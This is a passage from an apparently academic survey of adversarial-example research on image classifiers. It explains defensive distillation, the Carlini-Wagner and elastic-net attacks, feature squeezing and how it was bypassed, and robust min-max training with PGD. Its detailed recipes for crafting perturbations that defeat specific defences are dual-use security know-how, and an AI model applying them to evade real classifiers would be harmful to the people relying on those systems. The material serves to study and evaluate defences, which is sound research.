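Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) also used the pixel count to test a defence. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* reported that a training procedure called defensive distillation cut the success rate of their saliency-map attack on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner built attacks to refute this claim, and those attacks gave researchers a standard way of reporting results under L0, L2 and L-infinity.

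### A defence measured in pixels

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A small network learns from the probabilities that a large network outputs, instead of from plain labels. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size and changes the softmax, the formula that turns a network's final scores into probabilities. If Z₁ to Z_m are the final scores, or logits, for m classes, the softmax at temperature T is

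Fᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)/T) / (exp(Z₁(x)/T) + … + exp(Z_m(x)/T)).

The ordinary softmax has T = 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12% at T = 1, but 52.5% and 47.5% at T = 20. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image at that temperature.
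3. Train a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels.
4. Use the second network at T = 1 to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to make the second network's output change more gently around each image. They ran the saliency-map attack, which could change at most 112 input values, on 100 test images from each dataset. For each image, they tried all nine wrong labels. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

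| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature. The defence therefore seemed to have little downside, but it had been tested against only one attack, using one measure of perturbation size. Papernot and colleagues left other measures to future work. They also described the fast gradient sign method as minimising Euclidean distance, which suggests that researchers did not yet consistently associate each attack with a particular norm.

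In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) extended the claim to the fast gradient sign method. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of MNIST test images against an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against a network distilled at T = 100.

### Why the old attacks failed

Papernot and colleagues had found that distillation shrank the gradients an attacker uses by factors of more than 10³⁰, and they took this as a sign of a smoother classifier. But gradients can also shrink without the classifier becoming more robust. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 does not change which is largest, so every image keeps its label and its smallest adversarial perturbation stays the same size. However, a gap of 2 between two logits grows to 200, and the less likely class gets a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic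 rounds to zero. The gradient of the probabilities then rounds to zero too, so it gives an attack no direction in which to change the image.

Defensive distillation divides the logits by a temperature T in the softmax during training, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. This division is removed at test time, which leaves the logits large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the average sum of the logits' absolute values at 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

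Carlini and Wagner repaired the saliency-map attack by dividing the logits by T before computing the probabilities and their gradients. They also changed the scoring rule slightly and chose one pixel at a time instead of pairs. The repaired attack reached its target label on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, well below the limit of 112. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels, though they cautioned that they had tuned it for distilled networks.

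This refuted the L0 claim but not the L-infinity claim, because turning a black pixel white far exceeds an L-infinity budget of 0.3. To refute both, Carlini and Wagner needed attacks that kept the perturbation small under each norm.

### The choice of norms

Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks", gives two reasons for using three norms. Papernot's group had argued that distillation was secure under L0 and L-infinity, and most existing work had used L0, L2 or L-infinity. Carlini and Wagner wrote that "we pass no judgement on exactly which distance metric is optimal" and left the design of a better one to future research.

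Elsewhere in the paper they were more favourable, saying that they relied on previous work suggesting that Lp norms are "reasonable approximations of human perceptual distance". For details they referred readers to their discussion of distance metrics, where they named papers that used or argued for each norm. They offered no measurements there of what people perceive, and they said that no metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly, so their case for the three norms rested mostly on precedent.

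Carlini and Wagner's own pictures also suggest that the norms do not track perception equally well. On MNIST, they judged almost all of their L2 perturbations indistinguishable from the originals and most of the L-infinity ones hard to notice, but the L0 changes were visible. This is expected, since an attacker who minimises the number of changed pixels has no reason to keep each change small.

### The L2 attack

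All three attacks are white-box and targeted. They keep the two-term form of the L-BFGS attack, with a function f that measures how far the network is from giving the target label t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel between 0 and 1.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices for f, including the cross-entropy loss used in 2013. The one they adopted compares logits:

f(x′) = max(max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Z_t(x′), −κ).

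If κ = 0 and the logits are 8 for the current label, 5 for the target and 2 for a third class, then f is 3, the gap between the target's logit and the highest one. Once the target's logit matches the highest of the others, f is zero, and raising it further doesn't reduce f, so the optimiser only shrinks the perturbation. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target's logit exceeds all others by at least κ.

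In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven choices of f on MNIST, the logit version needed an average L2 perturbation about a fifth smaller than cross-entropy did. Three of the seven often failed to produce the target label.

Carlini and Wagner argued that some objectives work poorly because of how probabilities change between an image and its adversarial copy. The target's logit rises almost in a straight line, but its probability stays near zero for most of the way and then climbs steeply. An objective based directly on the probability therefore needs a huge c at first (about a million on average, for one of the seven), which is far too large once the probability starts to climb. They gave the same explanation for cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. If p is the target's probability, the derivative of −log p with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, which is close to −1 when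 p is small, so the gradient should not vanish at the start.

The logit objective also works against defensive distillation. Distillation produces large logits, which can make gradients through the softmax round to zero, but this objective bypasses the softmax.

To keep pixels in range, the attack replaces each pixel value with

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and optimises w instead of δ. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any value of wᵢ gives a valid pixel. For example, wᵢ = 0 gives 0.5 and wᵢ = 2 gives 0.98. This lets the attacker use Adam, a popular optimiser for training networks that has no built-in way to enforce limits. The substitution mattered less than the choice of f. Simply clipping the pixels after each step gave perturbations of almost the same length with the logit objective.

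The attack finds c by the same kind of search as the L-BFGS attack. For each value of c, it runs Adam on w, from several random starting points near the image if necessary, and keeps the shortest successful perturbation. It then rounds every pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels. If the network no longer outputs t after rounding, the attack adjusts pixels one at a time until it does.

The constant c multiplies the misclassification term, so the attacker wants the smallest c that succeeds. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they found for any c. The rounding step matters because their perturbations were often small enough for rounding to erase.

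### Adapting the attack to L0 and L-infinity

The L0 distance has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly and lets it change fewer pixels each time:

1. Allow every pixel to change and run the L2 attack.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of f at the altered image. This estimates how much the pixel contributed to the misclassification.
3. Restore the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and forbid any further change to it.
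4. Run the L2 attack again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution.
5. Stop when the L2 attack fails and return the last successful image.

The saliency-map attack adds pixels to the set it changes and never revises earlier choices, whereas the L0 attack removes pixels from the set and readjusts all the remaining ones after every removal. Neither attack is guaranteed to find the smallest possible set. Choosing which pixels to remove by the size of their change alone led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels, so both parts of the contribution estimate are useful.

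For L-infinity, the optimiser gets stuck if ‖δ‖∞ simply replaces the squared L2 length, because ‖δ‖∞ penalises only the largest change. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The next step may lower the first to 0.49, because it is penalised, and raise the second to 0.50, because that helps to fool the network. The following step may do the reverse, and the pixels can alternate indefinitely while the maximum stays at 0.50.

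Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(0, |δᵢ| − τ).

With τ = 0.45, the two pixels add 0.05 and 0.04 to the penalty, so the penalty favours reducing both changes. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever every change is below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. It stops when it can no longer get every change below τ. The printed formula omits the absolute value, so it would not penalise large negative changes.

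Carlini and Wagner's three attacks are in effect one method with different distance terms. The L0 attack uses the L2 attack as a subroutine, and the L-infinity attack keeps the same objective function f but measures the size of the perturbation differently.

### Results on ordinary and distilled networks

The table shows the average perturbation on MNIST when the attacker has to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on 42% of images, and every other attack succeeded on all of them.

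| Norm | Earlier attacks | Carlini and Wagner | Carlini and Wagner, distilled network |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 45 to 56 (saliency map) | 16 | 19 |
| L2 | – | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| L-infinity | 0.26 (fast gradient sign), 0.19 (iterated sign) | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The saliency-map attack had to change 45 pixels when it used probabilities and 56 when it used logits. The L2 row has no earlier figure because DeepFool cannot be targeted at a chosen label. When Carlini and Wagner ran their attack with the easiest label as the target, it needed a change of L2 length 1.36, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool.

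The improvement was large for L0 and L2 but modest for L-infinity. The fast gradient sign method's average change of 0.26 covers only the images on which it succeeded, so it understates the gap between that method and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The iterated sign method, however, also succeeded every time and needed only slightly larger changes. For the easiest labels on CIFAR-10, it needed a smaller change than Carlini and Wagner's attack (0.0078 against 0.0092), although they wrote that their attacks were never worse than earlier ones. Their L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than the alternatives, and 10 times slower than the iterated sign method.

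The saliency-map attack could not run on ImageNet because the images have too many pairs of input values to compare. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack reached random target labels by changing an average of 410 pixels, or 0.5% of the image. Under L-infinity, their attack needed an average change of 0.004, or one brightness level, when any wrong label would do. Random targets needed 0.006, and the hardest targets needed 0.01, or about two and a half levels. Both exceed the one-level change made by flipping each pixel's lowest bit, which Carlini and Wagner wrote was enough to produce any desired label.

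Carlini and Wagner reported a 100% success rate against distilled networks, but they counted an attack as successful however large the change to the image, so the rate means little without the distances. For the hardest target labels on MNIST, the average distance was 36 pixels under L0 and 0.25 under L-infinity, within the limits of 112 pixels and 0.3 that Papernot's group had used. Raising the distillation temperature had no effect on the average L2 distance.

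Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, where the L2 distance rose by a quarter. On CIFAR-10, the L2 distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60 and the L-infinity distance from 0.013 to 0.023, so distillation made attacks noticeably harder, though the perturbations remained small.

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network, setting the confidence parameter κ high so that it misclassified them confidently, then tested them on a distilled network. At κ = 40, nearly all the examples fooled the distilled network. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T made the saliency-map and L-BFGS attacks work against distilled networks, but the fast gradient sign method still failed, for reasons that remained unexplained.

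Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original defence. They attributed this partly to gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients an attack relies on without reducing the model's errors. They proposed a variant and tested it against the fast gradient method, the saliency-map attack and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. These attacks target different norms, but Papernot and McDaniel measured the perturbations by L2 length. The new model handled a large fraction of perturbations shorter than 4 from the first two attacks. Perturbations longer than 5 began to alter the digit itself.

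### One column for each norm

Carlini and Wagner hoped that researchers would use their attacks as a benchmark for new defences. Testing a defence against all three attacks meant reporting a result for each norm, but their closing advice asked only for robustness under L2, on the grounds that a defence that stops their L2 attack will stop the other two. For L0 this follows from the design, since the L0 attack cannot begin if the L2 attack finds nothing. For L-infinity it is only likely, because the two attacks share the function f but optimise different objectives.

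Researchers nevertheless began to report results separately for each norm. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested a defence against eleven attacks and grouped the results by L-infinity, L2 and L0, with Carlini and Wagner's attacks in every group. A companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), covers only Carlini and Wagner's three attacks.

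Feature squeezing simplifies an image before classifying it. One method reduces the number of brightness levels, down to black and white for MNIST. The other, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The table shows the share of MNIST digits that the network classified correctly after Carlini and Wagner's attacks tried to make it classify each one as the next digit.

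| Filter | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Black and white only | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Median of 3 by 3 pixels | 43% | 51% | 67% |

How well each defense works depends on the attack's norm, which an average over the three columns would hide. Rounding each pixel to black or white erases any change that does not carry it past 0.5, as in Goodfellow's argument for a large L-infinity budget on digits. It does nothing against an L0 attack, which changes a few pixels from black to white or from white to black. Median smoothing removes these isolated specks but is less effective against faint changes spread over the whole digit. The difference between norms was less clear on CIFAR-10, where median smoothing over 2 by 2 pixels restored between 83% and 88% of the images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attacks under each norm. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images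 from 94.84% to 89.29%.

Xu and colleagues then combined the filters into a detector. It compares the network's probabilities for the original image and each filtered version, and rejects the image if any difference exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold to reject at most 5% of the legitimate images used for calibration. On MNIST, the filters complemented each other because each covered a norm that the other handled badly. The black-and-white filter alone detected all of the successful L2 and L-infinity examples from Carlini and Wagner's attacks but only about 56% of the L0 ones. Adding median smoothing over 2 by 2 pixels raised the L0 figure to more than 91%, and the combined detector caught 98.2% of successful examples from all the attacks.

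The attackers in these experiments did not know about the filters, so a defence could do well under all three norms and still fail against an attacker who adapted to it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks that search for images the network classifies the same way with and without squeezing, which defeats the detector's comparison. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the combined detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by running existing attacks at stronger settings.

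### The missing L1 attack

The three-norm scheme skipped L1, the sum of the absolute changes, although research on spam and malicious PDF files had used it. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, noted that researchers in image processing often used L1 but had developed few attacks for it. They added an L1 term to Carlini and Wagner's objective:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

They called this the elastic-net attack, after a statistical method that uses the same mixture of penalties. At β = 0 it is Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. Raising β favours perturbations that leave many pixels untouched. The squared penalty on a change of 0.01 is only 0.0001, and its slope approaches zero as the change shrinks, so removing the change completely reduces the penalty very little. The slope of the L1 penalty, by contrast, is the same for small and large changes. L1 can therefore stand in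 for L0 while still providing a useful gradient for optimisation.

The tanh substitution did not work well with the new term. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 only lowered the average L1 distance from 22.46 to 22.27. Chen and colleagues instead took ordinary gradient steps on the rest of the objective and corrected each pixel afterwards. If a pixel is within β of its original value, the attack resets it to that value. Otherwise, the attack moves it β closer to the original and keeps it between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1 and an original value of 0.5, a pixel at 0.55 returns to 0.5 and a pixel at 0.8 moves to 0.7. With this method, the same increase in β cut the average L1 distance from 22.63 to 13.56.

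The next table compares three attacks on an undefended MNIST network with random target labels. All three succeeded every time. The elastic-net row uses β = 0.001 and the successful image with the smallest L1 distance found during the search.

| Attack | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 |
| Iterated sign | 71.39 | 3.472 | 0.227 |

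Each attack gives the smallest distance in the norm it was built for, so which one looks strongest depends on the norm used to compare them. Chen and colleagues argued that L2 and L-infinity are insufficient for evaluating robustness, because their attack succeeded every time despite its large distances in those norms. This is weak evidence, since an attack that makes larger changes ought to succeed.

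Their experiments on transfer and training give better reasons to take L1 seriously. When they made adversarial examples for an ordinary network and tried them on a distilled one, the elastic-net attack succeeded up to 99% of the time, compared with 88% for Carlini and Wagner's. They also retrained a network on each attack's examples. Training on elastic-net examples raised the average L2 distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed from 1.972 to 2.468, almost the same as the 2.470 from training on that attack's own examples. Training on Carlini and Wagner's examples helped less against the elastic-net attack, raising the L1 distance it needed from 14.11 to 15.49, compared with 17.04 for training on elastic-net examples.

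Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tried the attack on an MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. They made the examples on ordinary networks and did not limit the L-infinity distance. With κ = 30, 94.5% of the untargeted examples fooled the classifier, but their average L-infinity distance was 0.97, so the result did not contradict the claim that the classifier was robust to changes of up to 0.3. Sharma and Chen considered that limit unrealistic and argued that their examples had little visual distortion despite the large changes to individual pixels.

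They supported this with pictures rather than a test of human readers, and the main pictures used a weaker setting, κ = 10, where only 39.9% of the examples worked. Distances there averaged 19.2 in L1 and 2.64 in L2, slightly less than the smallest distances Goodfellow later found between real digits of different classes, 19.9 and 2.83. At κ = 30, the averages were 34.3 and 4.19, well above both. The κ = 30 examples may still have been easy to read, but their L1 and L2 distances could not establish that.

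## Robust optimization and the L-infinity ball

Mądry and colleagues used robust optimisation to train the MNIST classifier that Sharma and Chen attacked with L1-based examples. Robust optimisation is a branch of mathematics for finding the decision with the best worst-case result. The worst case covers only a stated set of possibilities, so someone has to choose that set.

### Uncertainty sets

Suppose a factory has to buy 3 tonnes of one material and 4 tonnes of another, both priced at 10 per tonne. The bill is 70 at these prices, but they may rise before the factory buys. The worst possible bill depends on which price rises the planner allows for.

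| Price rises allowed for | Worst bill |
|---|---|
| Each price by up to 1, independently | 77 |
| Both prices, with an L2 length of at most 1 | 75 |
| Only one price, by up to 1 | 74 |

The changes that a planner guards against form the uncertainty set. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) describes sets that resemble L-infinity, L2 and L0 bounds. Soyster's early model lets every number in the problem deviate at once, as an L-infinity bound does. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, and also El Ghaoui's group, used ellipsoids, which are stretched L2 balls. Bertsimas and Sim limited how many numbers can deviate, which resembles an L0 bound. The survey calls the size of such a set the "budget of uncertainty".

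The extra cost in the table follows the same dual-norm rule as the gradient steps of 2014. To protect a constraint a · x ≤ b against every change to a with a norm of at most Δ, one replaces it with

a · x + Δ‖x‖* ≤ b,

where ‖x‖* is the dual norm. For an L-infinity set, this adds 3 + 4 = 7 to the factory's bill, and for an L2 set it adds √(3² + 4²) = 5. L1 and L-infinity sets keep a linear problem linear, while an L2 set leads to a second-order cone program, a different kind of problem that computers can also solve efficiently.

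Ease of computation has always influenced the choice of uncertainty set. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, it largely determined the direction of the field's theory, since an unsuitable set can make an easy problem intractable. Probability can also guide the choice. If 100 numbers vary independently and symmetrically within their ranges, guarding against full deviations in any 30 of them keeps the chance of breaking a linear constraint at or below e^(−30²/200), or about 1.1%. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, also discuss how to specify an uncertainty set in a chapter on constraints that must hold with a given probability. This way of setting a budget doesn't work for adversarial examples, because an attacker does not pick perturbations at random.

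### Earlier uses in machine learning

Researchers applied robust optimisation to classifiers well before deep networks became common. In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) assumed that only the mean and covariance of each class were known. They minimised the worst-case misclassification probability over all distributions with those values, so their uncertainty set contained distributions rather than altered inputs. El Ghaoui (2002) outlined links between support vector machines and robust linear programming in a workshop talk, *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*. Globerson and Roweis published their feature-deletion classifiers in 2006.

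Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that the standard support vector machine already solves a robust problem. It minimises the training loss plus a penalty c‖w‖ on the size of its weights. They imagined an opponent who shifts the m training examples by δ₁ to δₘ within a shared budget:

‖δ₁‖* + … + ‖δₘ‖* ≤ c.

If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, the most loss this opponent can cause equals the ordinary loss plus c‖w‖. At least one example is on the wrong side of the boundary, where the loss rises linearly with distance, and the opponent can cause the maximum loss by using the whole budget on that example. The usual L2 penalty therefore protects against L2 disturbances, and an L1 penalty against L-infinity disturbances.

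Xu, Caramanis and Mannor objected to giving each example a separate budget, because all m examples could then receive their worst disturbance at once and the penalty could be m times as large. This objection is fair when the disturbance is noise, but weaker when an attacker can alter every test image. Later work on adversarial examples gave each image its own full budget.

They also suggested choosing the norm from data by splitting the training set into two equal parts, treating one as a disturbed copy of the other, and examining the direction and size of the differences. None of the papers that brought robust optimisation to neural networks in 2015 tried this.

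### Three papers from 2015

In November 2015, three groups proposed training neural networks on the worst case within a norm ball: Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*; Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*; and Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*. They all wrote down essentially the same problem:

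minimise over θ the sum, over the training images, of max L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

The robust optimization formulation did not specify a norm. Finding the exact maximum of the loss is intractable for a deep network, so each group replaced the loss with its linear approximation and took one step. With an L-infinity ball, this gives the fast gradient sign method.

Shaham and colleagues derived a step for each of three norms and trained networks with each one. They tested these networks on 1,203 adversarial digits and 1,712 adversarial CIFAR-10 images, which they had made using the same three kinds of step against the original networks.

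| Norm used in training | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, adversarial | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| L1 | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| L2 | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| L-infinity | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

L-infinity did best in every column, but this is weak evidence for the norm. The paper does not give the radii of the three balls, so a better-chosen radius could account for the differences. Every network also faced the same adversarial images, whereas a real attacker would make new ones for each. When Shaham and colleagues made new ones, they used only the fast gradient sign method, which favours the network trained on it.

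Mądry and colleagues later pointed out that one of the reported results, 70% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.7, could not be right. Any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey, and with ten equally common classes, no classifier can then get more than about 10% right. The reported accuracy was higher because the attack had failed to find the grey image.

Huang and colleagues derived steps for L1, L2 and L-infinity but trained with L2. They also measured every attack by its L2 length, 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Under their strongest attack, LeNet's accuracy on MNIST was 96.3% after training by their method, 90.4% after training by Goodfellow's and 50.1% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, without batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training), their method reached 75.0% and Goodfellow's 73.4%. Measuring attacks by L2 length favours L2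 training, just as testing with the sign attack favours L-infinity training.

Lyu and colleagues worked with a general p. Substituting the best step into the linear approximation turns the problem into ordinary training with a penalty on the gradient:

minimise L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

They preferred p = 2. They called the L-infinity penalty "unnatural" because it does not treat all directions in the input space alike, and they disliked the L1 version because it penalises only the largest entry of the gradient. Their experiments do little to settle which norm is better. A convolutional network trained with the L2 step misclassified 39 of 10,000 unaltered test digits, compared with 41 for the L-infinity step, and they tested robustness only with random Gaussian noise.

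In these papers, the norm was a setting that a researcher could change, and two of the three groups favoured L2.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the problem as

minimise ρ(θ) over θ, where ρ(θ) = E[max L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S].

The inner part of the formula describes the attacker, who searches the set S of permitted perturbations for the δ that gives the highest loss on an image x with label y. E averages that highest loss over the distribution of images and labels, which in practice means the training set. Training then looks for the parameters θ that minimize this average.

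Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on an image and a maximum loss of 3 over the permitted alterations, while for model B these losses are 0.3 and 0.5. Model A is better under the ordinary training objective, which uses the loss on the original image, but model B is better under the min-max objective, which uses the maximum loss.

Mądry and colleagues traced this kind of formulation to Abraham Wald, who published on such problems in 1939 and 1945. They valued it because it describes attacks and defences together. An attack on a fixed network is an attempt at the inner maximisation, and adversarial training is an attempt at the outer minimisation. They also argued that a small value of ρ guarantees that no permitted attack will succeed.

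With cross-entropy loss, any image the network mislabels has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because some wrong class is at least as probable as the right one, so the right one has a probability of at most ½. If an image's loss stays below ln 2 under every perturbation in S, then none of them can make the network mislabel it. Since ρ is the average worst-case loss and each vulnerable image adds at least ln 2 to the total, the share of vulnerable images is at most ρ/ln 2. If ρ is 0.1, an attacker can fool the network on no more than about 14% of images.

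This reasoning requires the true maximum. An attack finds only a lower bound on it, so a low loss under attack is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it. The guarantee also doesn't cover perturbations outside S.

### The choice of S

S does not have to be a norm ball. If S contains only the zero perturbation, the formula reduces to ordinary training. If S may differ from image to image, it can describe rotations, since a rotated image x′ is the original plus the perturbation x′ − x. The formula does not determine S, so whoever uses it must choose the set, as the factory's planner had to.

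Mądry and colleagues said that for images they chose S, the set of allowed perturbations, to capture perceptual similarity. They used the L-infinity ball because it "has recently been studied as a natural notion for adversarial perturbations", citing the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. They added that more comprehensive notions of similarity were an important direction for future research.

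This is an appeal to precedent, and the precedent fits only loosely. Goodfellow's group had based its argument on sensor precision and, for MNIST, on the pixels being nearly black or white. Neither argument is about how similar two photographs look to a person. Mądry and colleagues did not compare L-infinity with other measures of similarity.

The passage is the same in the first version of June 2017 and the final one of September 2019, but the claims around it changed. In the first version, Mądry and colleagues concluded that their MNIST networks were accurate against "a wide range of powerful adversaries". In the final version, they limited this claim to L-infinity-bounded adversaries and added tests under L2. But they made a bolder claim in the abstract than before, promising a guarantee "that would protect against any adversary". This is true only for adversaries who stay inside S.

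Neither version justifies the MNIST budget of 0.3, but the first gives a reason for the CIFAR-10 budget. Mądry and colleagues tried budgets of 2 and 8 brightness levels out of 255, and reported results for 8 because it was harder and "more clearly demonstrates the non-linear nature of the loss function". They picked 8 because it made an interesting optimisation problem, and didn't mention what a person could see or what an attacker could do. The final version keeps the budget of 8 but omits the explanation.

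### Projected gradient descent

For the inner maximisation, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD, a standard method for optimisation under constraints. The name refers to descent on the negative of the loss, so the attack actually climbs. With an L-infinity ball it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
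3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If the result is outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
5. Return to the second step until the set number of steps is complete.

The update rule is the one Kurakin and colleagues had used in their iterated sign method, and the random start is the main addition.

Take an image with two pixels, (0.40, 0.70), and let ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05. Suppose the attack starts at (0.47, 0.74), where the gradient is (2.0, 0.3). Both entries are positive, so the step adds 0.05 to each pixel and gives (0.52, 0.79). The first pixel is now 0.12 from its original value, more than ε allows, so the projection moves it back to 0.50. The second has changed by only 0.09, so it stays at 0.79. The next gradient is computed at (0.50, 0.79).

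The projection depends on the shape of the ball. The table shows what happens to the same perturbation, (0.12, 0.09), under three different budgets.

| Budget | Rule for the nearest point | Perturbation | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity of 0.1 | Clip each entry to between −0.1 and 0.1 | (0.10, 0.09) | (0.50, 0.79) |
| L2 of 0.1 | Multiply all entries by 0.1/0.15 | (0.08, 0.06) | (0.48, 0.76) |
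| One changed pixel | Keep the largest entry and undo the rest | (0.12, 0) | (0.52, 0.70) |

The nearest point z in the L-infinity ball to a perturbation δ minimises (z₁ − δ₁)² + … + (zₙ − δₙ)². Each zᵢ has its own limits and appears in only one term, so each can be chosen separately. The best zᵢ is δᵢ if that is within the limits and the nearer limit otherwise, which is the value clipping gives. The requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1 also sets a pair of limits for each pixel, so a single clipping operation can enforce both constraints.

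Under an L2 bound, how much one pixel can change depends on how much all the others change. If the perturbation is too long (0.15 here), the nearest point in the ball is in the same direction at distance ε, so every entry shrinks by the same factor. Clipping the pixels to the valid range afterwards keeps the image within the bound, though the result is not always the nearest valid image. The step usually changes as well. For their L2 tests, Mądry and colleagues moved along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

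For L0, the projection is simple to compute but works badly with small steps. In the example, it keeps the first pixel's change of 0.12 and resets the second pixel to its original value. The second pixel could replace the first only by changing more than 0.12 in one step, but each step is only 0.05, so the attack keeps its early choice unless the gradient at the first pixel changes sign. The L0 ball is also not convex, meaning that a straight line between two permitted perturbations can pass outside it, so many of the usual guarantees for projection methods do not hold.

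An L2 ball would thus have been nearly as convenient for PGD as an L-infinity ball, and only L0 poses a real difficulty. Mądry and colleagues did mention, however, that the sign step makes the step size easier to choose.

### Danskin's theorem

Training has to reduce a loss that already contains a maximisation. When θ changes, the worst perturbation changes too, and it isn't obvious that one can ignore this when computing the gradient. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which one can. Define the worst-case loss for one image as

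φ(θ) = max g(θ, δ) over δ in S, where g(θ, δ) = L(θ, x + δ, y).

If S is compact (for a norm ball, closed and bounded), g is differentiable in θ, its gradient varies continuously with θ and δ, and a single δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇g(θ, δ*),

with both gradients taken with respect to θ. In other words, one can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and train on the altered image as though it were ordinary data.

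For example, let g(θ, δ) = (θ + δ)² with δ between −0.1 and 0.1. At θ = 0.5, the worst δ is 0.1. With δ fixed at that value, the gradient of g with respect to θ is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. For positive θ, the worst-case loss is (θ + 0.1)², whose derivative at 0.5 is also 1.2.

A ReLU network does not meet the conditions, because its loss has kinks where a unit switches on or off. Max-pooling adds more kinks. Mądry and colleagues argued that these points form a set of measure zero, so training should never land on one. That is plausible, but a maximum can lie exactly on a kink because it is not a random point.

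PGD finds local maxima, while Danskin's theorem requires the global maximum. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" therefore applies the theorem to a smaller set S′ in which the local maximum is the global one. A gradient step then reduces the loss on the example PGD found, but the theorem no longer covers the rest of the ball, where PGD may have missed a worse example.

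The corollary they drew from the theorem is also flawed. It states that a step along the negative gradient at any maximiser reduces the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is not zero. In the example, at θ = 0, the perturbations 0.1 and −0.1 tie, with gradients of 0.2 and −0.2. The worst-case loss is already at its minimum of 0.01, and a step in either direction raises it. Their proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, which does not imply that it falls in the opposite direction. The corollary holds when the maximiser is unique.

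Huang and colleagues had proved a related result in 2015. It assumes that the worst-case loss cannot change arbitrarily fast, and it allows kinks because the formula only has to hold for almost every θ. It still requires the exact maximiser. In practice, the evidence for this kind of training is experimental. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training on both datasets.

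### Many maxima with similar losses

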